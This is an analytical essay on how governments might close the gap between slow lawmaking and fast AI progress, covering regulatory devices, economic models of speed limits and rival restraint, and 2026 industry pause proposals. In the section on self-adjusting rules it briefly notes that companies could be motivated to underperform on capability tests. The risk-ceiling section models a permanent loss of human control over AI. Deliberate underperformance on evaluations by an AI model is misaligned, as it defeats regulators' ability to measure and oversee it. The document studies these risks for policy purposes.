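Governments can narrow the gap between law and AI by changing the law faster or by slowing AI down. Legal scholars have mostly worked on the first approach. The second has had prominent supporters since at least 2023, when public figures signed a letter asking for a pause in "giant AI experiments", and some heads of AI companies joined them in 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree who needs a whole day to greet another tree, in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. By September he was calling for AI development to slow down.

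Both approaches require officials to act before they know much. *Regulation Tomorrow* (Fenwick, Kaal and Vermeulen, 2017) describes regulators who believe they must either make rules recklessly, without enough facts, or make none. The paper argues that caution usually wins and keeps useful products off the market. This is true of products that need permission, such as the engineered salmon, but anyone may release software, so a regulator that makes no rules leaves AI developers free to carry on. Most of the legal devices proposed since then are meant to let regulators act early with rules that are easy to correct.

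### Soft law

*Soft Law for Hard Problems* (Hagemann, Huddleston Skees and Thierer, 2018) argues that soft law has become the main way the United States governs new technologies, because Congress rarely legislates on them. Its definition of soft law includes agency guidance, workshops, industry standards and best practices that officials negotiate with companies. The US Transportation Department, for example, published guidance on driverless cars in September 2016, replaced it a year later and added to the new version in October 2018. During those two years, a bill on driverless cars passed the House but not the Senate.

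Guidance shortens drafting time and revision lag, but the enactment lag continues until the first binding law. Companies also tend to ignore guidance when compliance is costly or embarrassing. The driverless car guidance invited companies to publish safety assessments, but most companies testing cars had not published one by the end of 2018. In June 2021 the road safety agency used a power it already had to order companies to report crashes. Germany had a similar experience with the promises social media companies made in 2015.

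Soft law loses some legitimacy because nobody votes on guidance, and an American agency can usually issue it without asking for public comments. A company that objects may be unable to challenge the guidance in court, since it is not formally binding, and still not dare to ignore the agency that wrote it. Hagemann and colleagues acknowledge the accountability problem but consider soft law better than the realistic alternatives. Their case is weaker for an instrument like the August 2026 American framework for frontier models, which the public could not read.

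### Technology-neutral drafting

Legislators can try to avoid revisions by describing an effect or a function instead of a device. The EU's data protection regulation does this, which is why Italy could apply it to ChatGPT. Sometimes a few general words are enough. After a newspaper published the video rentals of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, Congress passed a privacy law in 1988 that covered "video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". In 2012 a federal court held that the last four words covered the streaming service Hulu, so Congress did not have to amend the law to cover streaming.

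But this approach made the law less certain. People later used the same statute to sue ordinary websites that showed a few video clips, and courts disagreed about which sites it covered.

Bennett Moses argues against relying on technology-neutral wording because drafters can only generalise about things they can imagine. The AI Act supports this argument. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission deliberately defined AI in terms that were neutral about methods and broad enough to include language models. The proposal still handled these models badly because it relied on the outdated assumption that every AI system has an intended use.

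### Sunset clauses

The legal scholar Paul Ohm argued in 2010 that statutes tied to one technology have an advantage because legislators must revisit the subject once the technology is obsolete. A sunset clause builds in this review by making the law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which caps the revision lag.

Experience suggests that sunset clauses force votes more reliably than they lead legislators to reconsider the law. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005. It extended them twice for a few weeks and then made 14 of them permanent. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and 35 other states followed within five years. About a dozen states later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because reviewing agencies took a lot of time and led to few closures.

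Sunset clauses create uncertainty because companies cannot know which rules will apply after the expiry date. A sunset clause on a safety duty also favours opponents of the duty, who only have to prevent a vote on renewing it.

A time limit can restrain the federal government too. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would override state AI laws for three years. Congress would have to legislate again to extend the override. Three years is short for an American statute, but at METR's estimated rate since 2023, AI's time horizon would double eight or nine times in that time.

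### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product on real customers for a limited time, under supervision and with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened the best-known one in 2016 and accepted 24 of the first 69 applicants. A sandbox mainly shortens regulatory delay, but it can also shorten a later revision lag because officials see how the product works before they rewrite the rules.

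There is fairly good evidence that sandboxes help companies. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli et al., 2020) found that companies in the British scheme raised about 15% more capital in the two years after joining than similar companies outside it. It is much harder to show that the scheme led the regulator to write better rules.

The AI Act requires every EU member state to have an AI sandbox, either its own or one shared with other states. Authorities may not fine a participant under the Act if it follows their guidance in good faith, but it remains liable for any harm to other people. The SANDBOX Act, a bill Senator Ted Cruz introduced in the US in 2025, is much looser. It would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations and renew them for up to ten years in total. The Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls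 this an unprecedented mechanism for broad deregulation. A ten-year exemption is hard to describe as a test. The bill would also let officials suspend rules that other agencies had made after public consultation.

Regulatory sandboxes are currently of little use for frontier models, because developers in most countries don't need permission to release a model and so face no approval delay that a sandbox could help them avoid.

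### Rules that adjust themselves

Legislators can write a formula or a trigger into a rule so that it changes with the facts. American stock exchanges learned the value of this from their market-wide circuit breakers. In 1988 they set the first one to halt trading when the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, then about 12% of its value. Share prices rose much faster than the trigger, which the exchanges had increased only to 350 points by October 1997. That month a fall of less than 5% stopped trading, and the market closed early after a second halt. The exchanges switched to percentages the following April, and the trigger has since risen automatically with the market.

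A formula can eliminate the revision lag for whatever it measures, but the right measure for AI is hard to find. The AI Act's compute threshold is now too low for some models and too high for others, and an automatic formula could move it in only one direction. Tying the rule to a benchmark would avoid this, but FrontierMath's hardest tier went from almost unsolved to saturated in 14 months. Legislators could instead cover the five or ten most capable models at any given time. That rule would not become outdated, but it would miss a dangerous model ranked eleventh and give companies a reason to do badly on the tests. The EU lets the Commission adjust the threshold by delegated act, which is slower than a formula but allows for judgement.

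Triggers also depend on data, so *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* combines them with standardised reports on where companies deploy robots and which tasks the robots take over. It also recommends funds that pay out automatically to affected workers and regions. Ordinary employment statistics would be a poor trigger. If robots take over transport in a warehouse while people still pick and pack, nobody loses a job at first, but the work and perhaps the pay have already changed.

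A formula gets its legitimacy from a single vote of the legislature, which then has to accept results it may not have foreseen. Companies get more certainty from a formula than from guidance, as long as they can calculate the result themselves.

### Software that helps regulators look ahead

Bagby and Packin propose that agencies use software to detect new activities sooner, which would shorten the part of the enactment lag before officials know there is anything to regulate. Fenwick and colleagues suggest watching venture capital, because investors fund a technology before most people use it. That signal existed for large language models, since Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, 21 months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. But investors also put billions into technologies that had little success, and a regulator that relied on investment as a signal would have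 prepared rules for those too.

Such software can also arrive late. After the 2010 flash crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission decided it needed a database of every order in the American stock markets. In 2012 it adopted a rule to create one, but brokers did not begin to send data until June 2020. Detection also does not address the other causes of delay that Bagby and Packin list, such as a Congress that does not want to regulate.

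### A speed limit on scaling

None of these devices makes the technology slower. Several economists published models in 2026 of what slowing it could achieve.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, consider a firm and a regulator who do not know whether a technology is beneficial or harmful. They can learn more by scaling it up, which risks harm, or by waiting, which postpones any benefits. The main assumptions are:

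- The firm cannot scale the technology back down.
- The firm learns at least as much as the regulator does.
- The firm is more willing than society to take risks, because it receives more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.
- The regulator can see how far the firm has scaled and can tax or forbid further scaling.

The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology if it ran the firm itself with only the information it has, and makes that path the speed limit. The firm pays nothing while it stays within the limit and faces a prohibitive penalty if it exceeds it. The regulator adjusts the limit as new evidence arrives.

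A cap is enough because the regulator never has to push a firm that goes slower than the limit. Suppose, for example, that society gains 1 from each unit of a good technology and loses 1 from each unit of a bad one, while the firm gains 1 or loses only 0.5. Ignoring what they might learn later, society wants to expand if the chance that the technology is good is above one half, and the firm wants to expand if the chance is above one third. If the firm privately learns that the chance is 40%, it wants to expand when society would not, and the cap restrains it. If it learns that the chance is 20%, it stops voluntarily, as society would want.

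Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives society the best guaranteed result, regardless of what the firm knows or how much risk it will accept. With a finite number of technology levels, it is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon partway through. However, the guarantee covers only the worst case. A firm that privately knows its technology is safe still has to wait, and society loses the benefits in the meantime.

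The model assumes that the regulator can change the cap as soon as it learns something, with no revision lag. This assumption is important for the pacing problem because a legislature that needs three years to amend a number could not run an adaptive speed limit and would have to delegate the job to an agency. A fixed speed limit would still help a slow legislature somewhat. If a law could hold AI's time horizon to one doubling a year, the horizon would grow about ninefold in the time the EU took to draft the AI Act, compared with 480-fold at METR's rate since 2023. However, no law can control the time horizon directly, and a cap on computing power would control it only loosely.

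Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limit should be, who should set it or how to enforce it. They also think, with hindsight, that the 2023 call for a pause was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal.

### Restraint between rivals

A speed limit needs a regulator, but companies might also restrain each other, and several of their leaders say they would like to. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, was willing to support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, agreed but thought a pause would be very hard to enforce.

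Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, examine when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm can develop at any speed from zero to a maximum, and safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of that maximum. There is no danger unless a firm's technology gets ahead of safety research. A disaster can then happen at any time, and it would end both firms' profits. Pacing means that both firms advance exactly as fast as safety research.

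A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own technology advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. Let λ be the hazard, or rate at which disasters happen, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same however far ahead of safety the firms are. Pacing can last only if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth in profits that both firms give up by pacing together. If the danger is smaller than that, they race, even if society would much prefer them to stop. If λ is above (1 − g)α, the danger exceeds even what a firm gives up by slowing down alone. In between, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

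In this middle range it matters how quickly the firms can see what the other is doing. Suppose a firm's new models stay secret for a time L before it deploys them. A firm can then cheat by racing in secret, and has built a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. Pacing survives only if L is no longer than a critical lag L*. With a constant hazard, the condition in the paper simplifies to

L* = U × ln[(U − N) / (U − P)]

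P is the value to a firm of pacing forever, N is the value of cheating if the rival notices at once, and U is the value of cheating if the rival never notices. If firms discount future profits at rate r, then P = 1/(r − g(α − β)), N = 1/(r − α + β + λ) and U = 1/(r − α + gβ + λ).

The next table uses invented but not absurd numbers. Safety research moves at half speed (g = 0.5), α is 0.5 a year, and β and r are both 0.3.

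| Disaster hazard per year | Longest secrecy at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| below 0.10 | none, because the firms race anyway |
| 0.11 | 4 months |
| 0.12 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 22 months |
| 0.25 or more | any length |

When the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile, a few months of secrecy can determine whether companies hold back. This supports laws that require companies to disclose their internal models, or placing outside evaluators such as METR inside the companies. Disclosure duties are also among the easiest AI rules to pass, as California showed. They would make restraint possible but could not ensure it, because however short the period of secrecy, two firms that each expect the other to race will both race.

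More transparency does not always help. In the *Racing to Ruin* model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can never restart and that each firm is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. If firms are very slow to detect that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster. Somewhat faster detection can remove an outcome in which both stop early, because each firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Very fast detection makes that outcome possible again. A modest disclosure law could therefore make matters worse in some circumstances, but the result depends on stopping being permanent, and a company that pauses training can normally resume.

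Both models have only two firms, which care about disaster only because it would end their profits. Real companies also disagree about how large the danger is, and a company that thinks it is tiny has no reason to slow down, however well it can see what its rivals are doing.

### A risk ceiling with a deadline

Governments that slow their own companies usually worry that a rival country will overtake them. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise to keep the danger below a ceiling and also keep the delay short. Gan's starting point is a set of options from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

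- a temporary pause, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research
- a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, for example models from nine months earlier
- a cap on the risk of catastrophe, for example 1% per company per month, as judged by outside assessors

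Gan models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. Gan follows the AI Futures Project's judgements that this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. In the model, the leading country can delay by up to 12 months, so it has 30 months in total.

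Without safety research, the monthly danger from the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve the danger about 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to it, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months, which fits into 30 months. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 divided by 30), no policy could keep both promises.

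Even that figure is too optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for development. Under Gan's workable policy, the first year goes entirely to safety research, and development then follows its original path a year late. By then computing power has quadrupled, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half. This policy fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed level. At that level, it reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not show whether any policy works.

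Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, so a regulator could not yet make this promise honestly. The 75% figure is one group's judgement, and Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%. A monthly ceiling also protects less than it seems to. If the combined risk from the three leading companies in Gan's scenario stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%.

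Slowing down can increase the danger. If safety research achieved nothing, the minimum shares of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would operate for longer. A delay helps only if people use it well, and that includes legislators. Koh and Sanguanmoo also mention time to build institutions and write laws as a reason for a speed limit. Yet Congress took more than 12 years to pass a law against genetic discrimination, though few members openly opposed the bill.

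A ceiling on risk sets the level of danger but not the length of the delay, which depends on how well safety research goes. If companies must instead devote a minimum share of computing power to safety research, the delay is fixed and the danger depends on the research. Officials can check computing power more easily than measure the risk of catastrophe, although a company could still label some ordinary research as safety work.

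### What AI companies proposed and did in 2026

In an open letter of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. They asked for preparations, not an immediate pause. The letter had 1,386 signatures by mid-September, according to its title as Fudenberg and Koh cite it. Amodei called for a slowdown that month, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call.

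On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation that would require developers to assess risks and admit outside testers, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The wait resembles the AI Futures Project's rule on older models. Gan tested that rule's lag under ten sets of assumptions about safety research, adjusting the lag's length for each. The effect ranged from lowering the chance of catastrophe by 36 percentage points to raising it by 12, because the lag adds most of its time near the end, when the models are most dangerous. The lag in Gan's main scenario is 21 months, so a wait of two or three months would probably have a much smaller effect in either direction.

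Sixty to 90 days would also almost certainly be too short for a legislature to pass a statute, but an agency that already had the necessary powers could study a new model and act in that time. The American stock market regulator needed 35 days to approve its first trading halts for individual shares, and China needed 90 to finish its generative AI measures.

Anthropic has begun to apply some of these proposals to itself. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Alignment means how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve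 future ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could indeed lose a good part of its lead in that time. But the pause may hardly change when anyone builds a dangerous model, since Anthropic's competitors are still working. The pause also moved staff to safety work, which may do more good than the delay itself.

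Axios reported in December that the investor David Sacks, who had helped to weaken Trump's June order on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that established companies want rules that protect them from competitors. Fudenberg and Koh note that other critics of government intervention have given similar warnings.

Some parts of the plan are more open to this charge than others. Outside testing and formal risk assessments would take a larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's, unless the law exempted small developers, and a power to block training could keep a new competitor out. The 60 to 90 day wait applies to models much stronger than existing ones, so it would mostly restrain the leaders and give followers time to catch up. Anthropic's own delay also puts it at some disadvantage while its rivals keep training.

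Motives are hard to judge from the proposals alone, because in a sincere agreement to slow down, as in a cartel, competitors jointly hold back a product that each would otherwise race to sell. American antitrust law restricts such agreements, so even companies with good motives have reason to ask the government to impose the limits.
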